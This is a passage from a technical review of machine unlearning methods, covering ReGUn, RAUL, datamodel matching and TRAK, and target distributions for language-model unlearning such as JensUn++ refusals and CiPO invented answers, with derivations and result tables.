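The reference distribution is probably not the main cause. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set, which has no forgetting term, also ended at 52.3% test accuracy, and SalUn and AMUN ended at about 53%. The further training itself is a likelier cause. Mirlach and colleagues had trained the original Swin-T with strong data augmentation, which distorts and partly erases images to prevent overfitting, but they left it out during unlearning. Bad Teacher kept its test accuracy at 60.6%. It trains on the original model's outputs for the retained images instead of their labels, and its hyperparameter search included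 lower learning rates than ReGUn's.

Comparing ReGUn with fine-tuning also helps measure what the reference distribution contributes. With 1%, 10% and 50% of the data removed, fine-tuning left the attack's AUC on Tiny-ImageNet at 62.5%, 62.4% and 61.5%. ReGUn brought it to 45.1%, 49.9% and 47.9%, with test accuracy almost the same as fine-tuning's or slightly better. Training toward the reference therefore removed most of the signal that an attacker could still use after fine-tuning.

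At 1% it went too far and left the AUC below chance (40.5% for the loss-based attack). *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that a lower score in this range does not always mean the removed examples are harder to identify.

Mirlach and colleagues did a second run for their ablations, in which they vary one part of the method at a time, with the retain weight fixed at 0.9 and the learning rate at 0.0005. With 1% of Tiny-ImageNet removed, the AUC was 56.1%, compared with 45.1% in the earlier run, and forget accuracy was 61.6%, almost the same as the retrained model's 61.5%. Both runs used the same method for building the target, so the settings alone determined whether the model stopped short of the retrained model or went past it.

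### Why a retrained teacher did no better

Mirlach and colleagues found that a retrained model was generally no better than the original model as the teacher that computes q, even though the original had trained on the removed data. On CIFAR-10, the average gaps with the retrained teacher were 1.70, 2.02 and 1.54 for the three shares of data removed, compared with 1.49, 1.99 and 1.64 with the original model. On Tiny-ImageNet, they were 5.76, 3.00 and 1.36, compared with 4.68, 3.00 and 1.34. Teachers that changed along with the student gave similar results.

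Averaging cancels much of the difference between the two models. In the invented probabilities above, they differ by as much as eight percentage points on a single held-out image, but some differences are positive and others negative, so no class differs by more than half a point after averaging.

Mirlach and colleagues measured this effect with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. They compared the two teachers' outputs on individual held-out images, then compared the average outputs for each of 1,000 batches of 128 images. Only 2.6% to 11.5% of the disagreement on individual images remained after averaging. Drawing a different set of held-out images changed the target two to six times as much as switching teachers did.

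Averaging also discards most of what makes a retrained model valuable. The difference between the two teachers' outputs was 1.3 to 1.7 times as large on removed images as on held-out ones for CIFAR-10, and 2.7 to 4.0 times as large for Tiny-ImageNet. ReGUn never runs its teacher on the removed images, so its targets cannot include this information even if the teacher is perfect.

The choice of held-out images also made little difference. Mirlach and colleagues tried drawing them without regard to class, and picking the one most similar to each removed image. Both changed the average gap by less than a point in every case, because the method still averages the outputs over the batch. On CIFAR-10, cutting the held-out set to 0.1% of its size, about five images, hardly changed the results. On Tiny-ImageNet, nine images were too few for the 200 classes. With half the data removed, the gap was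 6.37 with nine images, 1.37 with 90, and 1.42 with the full held-out set.

These results are good news for an operator with little spare data. They also suggest that the target carries little information beyond "be less certain", as one would expect from a target that is nearly uniform over a whole run.

### Removing a whole class

Averaging over held-out images cancels the differences between teachers only when those differences point in different directions. If the operator removes every ship, the original model still recognises ships, but a retrained model would give "ship" almost no probability because it never trained on one. In the example, the original model's average probability for "ship" is 0.27, and the retrained model's would be close to zero. Using more held-out images would not close this gap.

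If ReGUn matched the class mix when removing a whole class, it would teach the model to keep recognising that class. A batch of removed ships would be paired with a batch of held-out ships, so the target would give "ship" a probability of about 96%. Mirlach and colleagues therefore drew held-out images at random from all classes when they tested class removal.

They removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn from a ResNet-18, and three groups of 20 related classes from Swin-T on Tiny-ImageNet.

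| Data and teacher | Forget accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original model | 3.42% | 1.73 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained model | 0.00% | 0.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, original model | 1.39% | 4.72 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, retrained model | 0.02% | 4.42 |

The retrained model's forget accuracy was zero in both settings. On CIFAR-10, the better teacher more than halved the gap. SalUn matched that result without a retrained teacher, with a gap of 0.79 and a forget accuracy of zero. If an entire class must be forgotten, an operator can also set its probability in the target to zero by hand, but Mirlach and colleagues did not test this.

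When they removed only half of each class, the choice of teacher again made little difference, because both teachers had learned the class from the remaining half. ReGUn had the smallest average gap in both settings, 2.47 on CIFAR-10 and 5.67 on Tiny-ImageNet. But its forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.3%, compared with 90.6% after retraining, so it removed too little of the forget data's influence.

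### Balancing forgetting and retention

ReGUn depends on the weights λ_F and λ_R, but it may be possible to avoid choosing them. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAUL, which treats forgetting and retention as two separate objectives. Its reference is either a uniform distribution or the model's average output on a held-out set. RAUL uses the same reference for the whole forget set and does not match classes.

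At each step, RAUL computes one gradient for each objective and combines them with a rule called UPGrad. Suppose the retain gradient is (1, 0) and the forget gradient is (−2, 1). Their average is (−0.5, 0.5), and a step against it would lower the forget loss but raise the retain loss. UPGrad first removes from each gradient the part that conflicts with the other, which leaves (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1). The average of these is (0.1, 0.7), and a small enough step against it lowers both losses. Training can stop where no direction improves both. There are usually many such points, so training still ends at one compromise between the objectives, but without an explicit weight.

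RAUL also reverses the KL divergence, minimising KL(p_new‖q) where ReGUn minimises KL(q‖p_new). With a uniform reference over ten classes, this keeps the forget loss between zero and log 10, or 2.30. Both losses are lowest when the student's output equals the reference, but their gradients differ on memorised images. If the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the gradient on that class's score is 0.899 for ReGUn and 0.009 for RAUL. The reversed divergence, much like gradient ascent, has the weakest effect where the student is most certain.

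Khosrowshahli and colleagues tested RAUL with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using both UPGrad and a fixed weighted sum of the two losses. The gap is the average of the differences in retain accuracy, forget accuracy, test accuracy and a membership score.

| Method | Forget accuracy, 10% removed | Test accuracy, 10% removed | Gap, 10% removed | Forget accuracy, 50% removed | Test accuracy, 50% removed | Gap, 50% removed |
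|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 94.3% | 94.3% | 0 | 80.5% | 79.7% | 0 |
| Uniform, fixed weights | 99.0% | 91.6% | 3.24 | 98.4% | 92.5% | 10.70 |
| Uniform, UPGrad | 98.6% | 92.0% | 2.53 | 88.8% | 84.8% | 6.75 |
| Held-out, fixed weights | 92.7% | 92.1% | 2.72 | 96.1% | 90.7% | 9.52 |
| Held-out, UPGrad | 93.5% | 92.4% | 2.23 | 98.0% | 92.1% | 9.22 |

UPGrad gave a smaller gap than fixed weights in all four comparisons. The best of six other methods had a gap of 6.06 with 10% removed and 10.77 with 50% removed.

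RAUL's advantage over other methods is less convincing than it looks, because Khosrowshahli and colleagues average each method's results over a range of learning rates instead of using the best one. A method therefore scores badly if it fails at some of them. With 10% of the data removed, gradient ascent's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 30 points. Fine-tuning had a gap of 8.44 in these tests but 2.79 in those by Mirlach and colleagues, who tuned its learning rate but also used a different membership test. RAUL's results are averaged in the same way, so they do show that it is less sensitive to the learning rate.

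The 50% results have a more serious problem, because the retrained model reached a test accuracy of only 79.7%, while a ResNet-18 retrained on half of CIFAR-10 reached 90.3% in experiments by Mirlach and colleagues. When the retrained model is unusually weak, a method that lowers the original model's accuracy can look like successful unlearning. The uniform reference with UPGrad had the smallest gap partly because its test accuracy fell to 84.8%. The held-out reference with UPGrad, at 92.1%, would be closer on test accuracy if the comparison used 90.3%.

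It is also unclear why the two references gave such different results. With UPGrad and 10% of the data removed, forget accuracy was 98.6% with one and 93.5% with the other. But if the held-out set contains equally many images of each class, the average output on it should be close to the uniform reference of 10% per class.

### The original model's own prediction as a target

ReGUn and RAUL do not preserve the differences between removed examples. Using the original model's prediction on each removed example as its target preserves them with the least computation. In the three-point example, this gives the same target as held-out data would. The model has one weight, so it predicts 9/7 for every point with an input of 1, whether or not it trained on that point. Training toward this target gave a weight of 44/49, the same as one influence-function step.

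The two agree for every linear model trained with squared error. Let L(w) be the original training loss, including a penalty on large weights, and let w* be the weights that minimize it. For a removed example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the original prediction is ŷᵢ = xᵢ · w*. The new objective J(w) is L(w) with yᵢ replaced by ŷᵢ for every removed example.

Replacing the label changes that example's gradient from xᵢ(xᵢ · w − yᵢ) to xᵢ(xᵢ · w − ŷᵢ). The difference is −xᵢ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ), which does not depend on w. Summed over the forget set, the differences come to −g_F(w*), where g_F(w*) is the forget set's gradient at the original weights. So

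∇J(w) = ∇L(w) − g_F(w*)

Because L is quadratic with its minimum at w*, its gradient is ∇L(w) = H(w − w*), where H is the Hessian of the full training loss. Setting ∇J(w) to zero gives H(w − w*) = g_F(w*), and therefore

w = w* + H⁻¹ g_F(w*)

This is the influence-function step.

In this case, choosing an output distribution and estimating the effect of the data from gradients are the same calculation. The influence step is easier in practice because it needs only the Hessian and the forget set's gradient, while minimising J requires training on the retained data. In logistic regression, the formula for ∇J still holds, but ∇L is no longer linear, so the influence step is only the first Newton step toward the minimum of J, and further steps would change the result.

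The derivation also explains the remaining error. The original prediction is a flawed target because C's label helped to produce it. When the operator removes a single example, the step covers a fraction 1 − h of the distance to the retrained model, where h = xᵀH⁻¹x measures how strongly the example's label affects the model's prediction on it. For C, h is 1/7, so the step covers 6/7 of the distance.

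Refreshing the target reduces this error. If the operator takes the new model's prediction at C's input, 0.898, as the next target, the weight becomes 0.843, and another round gives 0.835. Each round divides the remaining error by seven, and the weight converges to 5/6. But each round also trains on A and B, and training on them alone would reach 5/6 directly.

In a large network that fits its training data, the original model's prediction on a removed example is almost the same as the example's label. Training toward that prediction changes nothing, for the same reason that the influence step vanishes when g_F(w*) is zero. ReGUn avoids this by running the original model only on images it has not memorised, but it loses the differences between removed images. Keeping those differences requires estimating what the retrained model would output on each removed image.

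## Predicting the retrained model's outputs and training toward them

Georgiev and colleagues divide this problem into two steps. In the first, called oracle matching, they assume the operator knows the retrained model's outputs on the removed examples, and show that briefly fine-tuning the model toward those outputs is enough. The second step replaces the unknown outputs with estimates from a datamodel, a function that uses the list of a model's training examples to predict its output on a given input. The full method, datamodel matching, gives each removed example its own target, which ReGUn and RAUL cannot do.

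### Oracle matching

Oracle matching works with logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. It starts from the original model and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of retained examples and add the whole forget set.
2. For each example x in this combined set, compute the squared difference between the current model's logits and the retrained model's, ‖f_x(w) − f_x(w_retrained)‖².
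3. Update the weights to make these differences smaller.

Training toward the retrained model's predicted outputs solves the missing-targets problem, because the loss is lowest when the outputs are right and nobody has to guess when to stop. In the three-point example, the target of 5/6 gives exactly the right weight whether A and B keep their labels or also use the retrained model's predictions as targets.

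Georgiev and colleagues tested the method with a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, using nine forget sets. Three were random samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 images. The other six were groups of similar images, such as dogs facing the same way, which are harder to remove. They also tested it with a ResNet-18 on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet with 17 broad classes. They measured success with KLoM, a metric they developed to compare unlearned models with retrained ones.

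Oracle matching came close to the retrained models using less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Retraining from scratch for fewer epochs needed more than 60% to do equally well on the forget set. A retain sample of about 4% of the data (2,000 images for CIFAR-10) was enough for the model to give the right outputs on most other retained images too. Results on the forget set improved when removed images made up a larger share of the fine-tuning data.

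Oracle matching is also much less sensitive to its settings than SCRUB. SCRUB gave reasonable results only for learning rates within a range of less than a factor of ten, while oracle matching worked over a much wider range. With oracle matching, once the outputs for an image matched well, they usually stayed matched.

The largest remaining errors were on retained images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning partly undoes the original model's overfitting to these images, whereas a retrained model would also overfit to them. A test on Living-17 supports this. Training the models with data augmentation, which reduces overfitting, lowered the 95th percentile of KLoM on the retain set from 2.88 to 0.62 with the same unlearning settings. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports another difference from retraining, which is that a matched model relearns the forget set faster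 than the retrained model learns it.

### Why the removed examples speed up fine-tuning

Georgiev and colleagues analyse oracle matching in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty of λ‖w‖² on large weights. They assume the model has more weights than training examples. In this setting, ordinary training on the retain set eventually reaches the retrained model, so the comparison is only about which method reaches it faster.

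Let X be the matrix with one training input in each row, and X_R the same matrix with only the retained inputs. When each step uses all the relevant data and has learning rate η, it multiplies the difference from the retrained weights by

I − 2η(X_RᵀX_R + λI) for training on the retain set

I − 2ηXᵀX for oracle matching

Most of the necessary change is in directions that don't affect predictions on the retain set. X_RᵀX_R contributes nothing in these directions, so training on the retain set makes progress there only through the penalty. Oracle matching also trains on the removed inputs, which have components in these directions.

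The synthetic experiment uses 100 data points and a model with 400 weights, and removes five of the points. With λ = 4, the directions of the retained inputs account for less than 0.01% of the change that retraining makes. In the other directions, training on the retain set at a learning rate of 0.0005 closes 0.4% of the remaining distance per step. For random data of this size, oracle matching should close roughly 10% per step even in its slowest direction. With λ = 400, training on the retain set closes 40% per step in those other directions, and in the experiment it was slightly faster than oracle matching.

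Oracle matching on retained points alone made almost no progress, even with perfect targets. Combining training on the retain set with gradient ascent on the forget set made rapid progress at first, then diverged.

When each step used a small random batch, oracle matching was faster at both values of λ. At the retrained weights, every example's matching loss is zero, so no batch moves the weights away. The gradient of the ordinary training loss is zero there only when summed over the whole retain set, so an individual batch can still move them. For a fixed learning rate within a certain range, Georgiev and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance from the retrained weights shrinks exponentially with the number of steps t for oracle matching, but no faster than 1/t² for training on the retain set.

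The proof assumes that the targets are exactly right. A linear model with more weights than examples can fit any set of targets, so any error in them would carry over in full to the unlearned model. The theory explains why fine-tuning toward good targets is fast, but the accuracy of the result depends on how accurately the targets are predicted.

### How a datamodel predicts an output

Georgiev and colleagues use linear datamodels, which researchers had developed earlier to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. For an input x and a set of training examples S, the predicted output is

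f̂_x(S) = β₀ + Σ βᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the examples in S. The coefficient βᵢ(x) estimates how much the output on x rises when example i is in the training data. The output is a single number, such as one logit, so a classifier with ten classes needs ten datamodels for each image.

To find the coefficients, the operator trains m models on random halves of the data, S₁ to S_m, and records each model's output on x. The coefficients are the ones that minimise

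(1/m) Σ (f̂_x(Sⱼ) − f_x(Sⱼ))² + λ Σ |βᵢ(x)|

where f_x(Sⱼ) is the recorded output. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each datamodel has 50,000 coefficients, but Georgiev and colleagues trained at most 40,000 models and used 20,000 for their main results. The second term makes up for the shortage of observations by setting most coefficients to zero. The same trained models serve for every input, and only the regression has to be repeated.

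To predict the output after removing the forget set F, the operator starts from the original model's output and subtracts the forget set's coefficients:

target(x) = f_x(w*) − Σ βᵢ(x), with the sum over F

Suppose the forget set is ten similar dog photographs, and the original model gives one of them a "dog" logit of 8. If that photograph's own coefficient is 3 and the other nine have coefficients of 0.3 each, the target is 8 − 3 − 2.7 = 2.3. The formula does not use the coefficients of retained examples, so errors in them do not affect the target.

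The coefficients describe an example's average effect across random halves of the data, which can differ from its effect on the full dataset. The difference is extreme in the three-point example because the dataset is so small. Removing C from the full dataset lowers the prediction at its input by 0.452, while removing it from the smaller sets {B, C}, {A, C} and {C} lowers the prediction by 0.533, 1.167 and 2. A regression over all eight possible training sets gives C the average of these four effects, 1.038, so its target is 0.248 instead of 0.833. Training toward that target while keeping the labels of A and B gives a weight of 0.750, still closer to 5/6 than the original weight.

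With 50,000 images, leaving out half changes each example's effect much less. This smaller change may still help explain why Georgiev and colleagues got slightly better results when they multiplied all the coefficients by about 0.9. About the same factor worked for different kinds of forget set, so an operator could find it once with a trial removal.

Averaging over subsets also helps when the forget set contains duplicates. Suppose it contains two copies of a photograph, and either copy alone would teach the model the correct label. Removing one copy from the full dataset changes nothing, so an influence function gives each copy an effect close to zero. But random halves often contain one copy without the other, so the regression gives each copy half of their joint effect, and subtracting both coefficients gives the right target. This works less well for larger groups. With five copies,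 the coefficients add up to only 5/16 of the joint effect, because a copy only makes a difference when the other four are absent, which is rare in a random half.

### Results of datamodel matching

An operator who only answers queries could stop here and correct the original model's outputs by subtraction, without changing its weights. In tests by Georgiev and colleagues, the corrected outputs were close to those of retrained models for almost all images. But privacy rules may require the operator to delete the original model, and every new query would need its own datamodel. The operator would also have no unlearned model to share for others to fine-tune.

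Datamodel matching therefore uses the predictions to train new weights. It draws one sample of retained examples, predicts the retrained model's outputs for that sample and for the forget set, and runs the same fine-tuning as oracle matching. On KLoM, it did almost as well as oracle matching, which uses the retrained model's actual outputs. It did clearly better than SCRUB, gradient ascent and training on the retain set. Several of these older methods often scored worse overall than leaving the model unchanged.

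Datamodel matching also preserved accuracy on new images. Georgiev and colleagues report each method's CIFAR-10 test accuracy at the settings that gave its best KLoM result on the forget set. Across the nine forget sets, datamodel matching scored between 89.5% and 89.9%. SCRUB fell as low as 81.6%, and for one forget set gradient ascent fell to 10.9%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

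The retrained models scored 88.3% to 88.5%, so datamodel matching was about one percentage point more accurate than the models it was meant to imitate. The gap already exists in the corrected outputs, before any fine-tuning. The extra accuracy is still a difference from retraining, even though a user would be unlikely to object to it.

### Which parts of the prediction matter

An example's own coefficient is usually the largest in its datamodel, so a simpler prediction might subtract only that coefficient. Georgiev and colleagues compared this prediction with subtracting the full sum on two CIFAR-10 forget sets. For 1,000 random images, the two did equally well, since two random images rarely affect each other. For 100 similar images, the simpler prediction was clearly worse, especially for the images that were hardest to match. In the earlier example with ten dogs, it would set the target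 at 5 instead of 2.3. Multiplying the examples' own coefficients by a larger constant did not fix the problem. Real deletion requests may well concern related examples, such as all the photographs of one person, so the effects between examples are likely to matter.

They also varied the number of models used to fit the coefficients from 1,000 to 40,000. They evaluated the predictions directly with the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across models retrained on random subsets of the data. This score kept rising as they added models, but the unlearning results began to level off, and 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning. They attribute this to the score testing predictions for large random removals, while unlearning only requires accurate predictions for small and often non-random ones.

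Of the options they tried, TRAK used the least compute, and it needs no regression on retrained models. It approximates influence functions by computing each example's gradient at several saved checkpoints and compressing the gradients with random projections. Datamodel matching did worse with TRAK than with fitted datamodels, but it still outperformed all the older methods given the same amount of fine-tuning.

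Georgiev and colleagues say TRAK took a thousandth of the computation that the fitted datamodels did. The datamodels required 20,000 training runs, and a thousandth of that is 20 runs, but TRAK used 300 checkpoints. The figure is therefore plausible only if many checkpoints came from the same run.

### A combination of the two families

With TRAK, datamodel matching belongs to both families of unlearning methods. It estimates the effect of the removed data from gradients, as influence functions do, but uses the estimate to adjust the model's outputs instead of its weights. It then trains the model toward the adjusted outputs, as reference-matching methods do. The calculation determines the reference, so the operator does not have to choose one.

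In the three-point example, the influence-function step predicts an output of 44/49 at C's input. Training with this as C's target, while keeping the labels of A and B, gives a weight of 289/343, or about 0.843, the same as one refresh of the target gave earlier.

This is closer to 5/6 than the influence-function step alone, but the improvement comes from the labels of A and B. Datamodel matching, as Georgiev and colleagues define it, also uses predicted outputs for the retained examples. With influence estimates for all three points, the targets would be 44/49, 88/49 and 44/49, and the weight would again be 44/49. So in this example, fine-tuning on predicted outputs alone does not improve on the gradient estimate.

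In a deep network, by contrast, an influence step on the weights relies on a linear approximation of the whole network. Fine-tuning recomputes the network's outputs and gradients at every step, so it can reach the targets even where that approximation fails. But it cannot correct a wrong target. Datamodels have an advantage in predicting the targets because they are fitted to the results of actual training and do not depend on gradients that may have vanished by the end of it.

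### The cost of the predictions

The comparison with retraining includes the compute for fine-tuning but not for building the datamodels, which requires training 20,000 models, each on half the data. An operator with a single deletion request would use far less compute by retraining once.

Georgiev and colleagues reply that this preparation is done only once and can serve many requests, since the same datamodels work for new forget sets. They also note that other unlearning papers leave out preparation compute in the same way. Whether the reply is convincing depends on the number of requests. The table estimates how many removals it takes to save as much compute as the preparation used, assuming that training on half the data takes half the compute of a full run and that each removal saves 95% of the compute of a full retraining.

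| Source of the predictions | One-time cost, in full training runs | Removals needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 models | 10,000 | about 10,500 |
| 1,000 models | 500 | about 530 |
| TRAK, at the reported thousandth of the cost | 10 | about 11 |

An operator who can batch requests needs fewer retrainings, so the datamodels take even longer to save as much computation as they required. They may also become outdated. Georgiev and colleagues tested only single removals, and they expect that after many removals the model could drift so far that the datamodels need recalibrating. The reply is therefore reasonable for TRAK and possibly for 1,000 models, but weak for the 20,000 models used for the main results.

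The method also needs more computation as the number of outputs grows. A language model computes a logit for each of tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position in a text. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that predicting every logit would take too much computation for such models, and their experiments cover only classifiers with 10 or 17 classes.

### Newer ways to predict retrained outputs

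Any better way to predict the retrained model's outputs should also improve datamodel matching. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes influence functions exactly instead of approximating them. It gives each training example a weight in the loss and differentiates a chosen output with respect to these weights, working backwards through every training step. The derivatives are the coefficients of a linear datamodel.

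They removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, retrained, and compared the retrained models' losses on test images with the predicted losses. The rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when they removed larger subsets, up to 20% of the data, because the datamodel is a linear approximation around the full dataset.

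MAGIC predicts how one particular training run would have ended, given the same starting weights and data order. It requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have predictable effects, so some standard procedures need adjusting first.

The method's main drawback for unlearning is that predicting each output takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Oracle matching on CIFAR-10 needs targets for the forget set and about 2,000 retained images, with ten logits per image. The retained images alone would take as much compute as 60,000 to 100,000 training runs, several times more than the 20,000 half-size runs the method would replace. Ilyas and Engstrom mention near-perfect unlearning as a possible use but do not test it.

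In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by sharing it across many outputs. One backward pass through training can measure the effects on any weighted combination of outputs, so they choose a few informative combinations and use those to estimate the effects on individual outputs. Each backward pass needs an additional forward pass. The table gives the linear datamodeling score for the version of their method designed for that score, measured on 500 outputs after removing 1% of the data.

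| Backward passes | Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | Language model, TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Cutting the computation to a fifth therefore roughly halves the accuracy. That might still be accurate enough for unlearning, since Georgiev and colleagues found that better scores brought diminishing returns there, but Chen and colleagues do not test this.

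Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Unlearn*, predict the retrained model's weights instead of its outputs. They repeatedly draw a small sample of the data, train a model on it, choose some examples to remove and retrain without them. They use the resulting pairs of original and retrained models to train a small neural network, which takes the original weights and summaries of the full sample and the removed examples, and predicts the retrained weights. Once this network is trained, removing data takes a single pass through it and no fine-tuning.

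The network has to output every weight of the model, so the method suits models with few parameters and very large datasets. The network also learns from samples much smaller than the dataset the operator will use it on. As with datamodels fitted on random halves, an example's effect in a small sample may be larger than its effect in the full data. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how much the unlearned model's loss can exceed the retrained model's, and the bound shrinks as the network's prediction error falls. In their comparisons, they remove one random example per run from datasets of 19,020 to 11 million examples and measure test accuracy and running time. Removing one example from a dataset that large would hardly change any model's accuracy, so good accuracy in these tests is little evidence of unlearning.

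## Target distributions for language models

Datamodel matching takes too much computation for language models, so most unlearning methods for them train toward an assumed output distribution for a model that never learned the removed fact. The assumed distributions differ widely between methods.

### Why text is harder

Most of the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer have nothing to do with the fact to be removed. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, give the example of a model that must forget the title of Stephen King's first published novel. If it answers with a full sentence, only the word "Carrie" expresses the fact, and a model that had never read about the novel could produce the rest. They therefore define the ideal objective at the position where the fact first appears:

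KL(p_new ‖ p_retrained)

where both distributions are over the next token, given the question and the answer so far.

A retrained model can also guess many of the tokens in a removed text. TOFU is a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. In *TULIP* (2026), a model trained without 5% of the TOFU data still reached 61% accuracy on the target tokens in that 5%, so a method that pushes this accuracy to zero lowers it too far.

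The same fact can also answer many different questions. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote direct questions ("How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"), reversed questions that give the number and ask for the shuttle, and indirect questions that mention only a disaster in January 1986. They used only the direct questions to train a Llama model to forget the topic with negative preference optimisation (NPO), the more stable variant of gradient ascent. The model then revealed 16% of the facts when asked directly but 92% when asked in reverse.

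Researchers can rarely retrain a large model for comparison. TOFU avoids this problem by using invented authors, whom a model learns about only in a short fine-tuning run that researchers can repeat without the forget set. RWKU, the benchmark of real-world facts, has no retrained model to compare against.

Even where a retrained model exists, its behaviour depends on the rest of its training. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) shows a retrained TOFU model answering a question about a removed author's birth date. The model confidently gave August 12, 1971, but the correct date was June 9, 1951. When Peleg and colleagues instead asked an ordinary Llama chat model about things that do not exist, it replied that it could not verify the information. Both models lacked the information they were asked for, but the TOFU model had just trained on 3,600 confident answers about other invented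 authors, which probably explains why it made up a date.

### Refusals

JensUn++, the method of Peleg and colleagues, trains the model to refuse. They take the wording of the refusal from the model's own replies about non-existent facts. At each position, the loss is

JS(p_new ‖ refusal token) on forget questions, JS(p_new ‖ p_original) on retained questions

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the refusal token has a target probability of 1. This divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, so a refusal token that the model finds very unlikely cannot dominate the loss as it would with cross-entropy. The first token gets half the total weight, because a wrong first token changes everything that follows. The method also rescales the forget loss during training to keep its gradient about as large as the retain loss's.

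A model that has learned only to begin with a refusal might still complete an answer that someone else has started. JensUn++ therefore also trains on sequences that open with part of the true answer and then switch to the refusal.

Peleg and colleagues removed four topics in turn, each with 25 facts: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They counted a fact as known if the model revealed it in reply to any wording of any question about it. The table gives results, in percent, for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The last column covers the retained questions closest to the removed topics, such as the year of Challenger's first flight.

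| Method | Facts still known | Gibberish answers | Retained questions correct | Closest retained questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 0.4 | 53.2 | 44.0 |
| GradDiff | 38 | 84.1 | 47.4 | 17.3 |
| PDU | 33 | 79.6 | 51.8 | 30.7 |
| NPO | 29 | 25.3 | 43.3 | 24.0 |
| JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 25.3 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 38.7 |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on retained data, PDU limits how much performance the model may lose on retained data, and JensUn is the earlier version of the method. All were trained on the same wide range of questions. That range matters about as much as the choice of method. On the Challenger topic, adding reversed questions and a broader set of retained ones cut the share of facts that NPO failed to remove from 96% to 12%.

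These results show that JensUn++ reliably stops the model from giving the answers, but not that it matches a retrained model, because there was none to compare with. The target is also further from what an ignorant model would say, because Peleg and colleagues added "Unfortunately," before the model's natural refusal after finding that this worked better. A model that always refuses in the same words may reveal which facts its operator removed.

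### Invented answers

Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, raise this objection to refusals and train the model to give a false answer instead. Their method is for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and can reveal a removed fact in those steps. It works as follows:

1. The original model invents a false answer to each forget question, then writes reasoning that leads to it without using the removed fact.
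2. The model trains on these invented responses for a few passes.
3. In each later round, the current model answers the forget questions again. Training then makes the invented response more likely relative to the model's latest one.

The loss in the later rounds is

preference loss + α · cross-entropy on the invented responses + ω · retain loss

The preference loss compares the two responses by their average log-probability per token. The method collects new answers in each round, which lets it target whatever the model still reveals.

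The table gives results on a version of TOFU with reasoning steps, after removing 10% of the data. The forgetting scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means less of the removed information appears.

| Method | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in reasoning | Model utility | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 62% |
| Refusal with reasoning | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0% |
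| Scrambled activations (R²MU) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 57% |
| CiPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 59% |

CiPO has the best balance, but Li and colleagues do not report scores for a retrained model, so readers cannot tell whether 0.55 is too high or too low. A perfect score would probably be wrong, because even before their model had learned anything about the invented authors, its answers had a word-overlap score of 0.40 with the correct ones, compared with 0.79 afterwards.

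In another test, on private facts about real public figures, CiPO cut accuracy on the forget set from 80% to 32%, while accuracy on the retain set rose slightly, from 79% to 81%. A refusal method that trained only on the final answers cut forget accuracy to 5%, but retain accuracy fell to 10% because the model refused nearly everything. CiPO's reasoning still leaked a good deal, although its leak score fell from 0.79 to 0.44.

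Li and colleagues describe the invented response as the output the model would give if it had never been trained on the removed knowledge. The retrained TOFU model did invent a date, which supports this description. But a model that invents an answer usually spreads its probability over many possible answers. Suppose a retrained model would assign equal probability to 100 towns as someone's birthplace. A model that puts all its probability on one false town has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from that distribution, the same as a model that puts it all on the true town. Training toward a single invented answer moves the probability to a different answer without spreading it out.

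### The side effects of training on false answers

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared three kinds of method on RWKU, which covers 200 real public figures. They defined the retain cost as the drop in accuracy on retained questions divided by the drop on forget questions. They also measured how well each model avoided hallucinations on HaluEval, a test unrelated to the removed people. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

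| Method | Type | Forget accuracy | Retain cost | Hallucinations avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 92% | – | 71% |
| Gradient ascent | Suppression | 47% | 0.28 | 66% |
| NPO | Suppression | 35% | 0.33 | 66% |
| Refusal tuning | Refusal | 52% | 0.44 | 85% |
| DPO toward refusals | Refusal | 45% | 0.54 | 92% |
| AltPO | False answers | 28% | 0.61 | 45% |
| DPO toward false answers | False answers | 37% | 0.92 | 45% |
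| Plain training on false passages | False answers | 62% | 1.30 | 38% |

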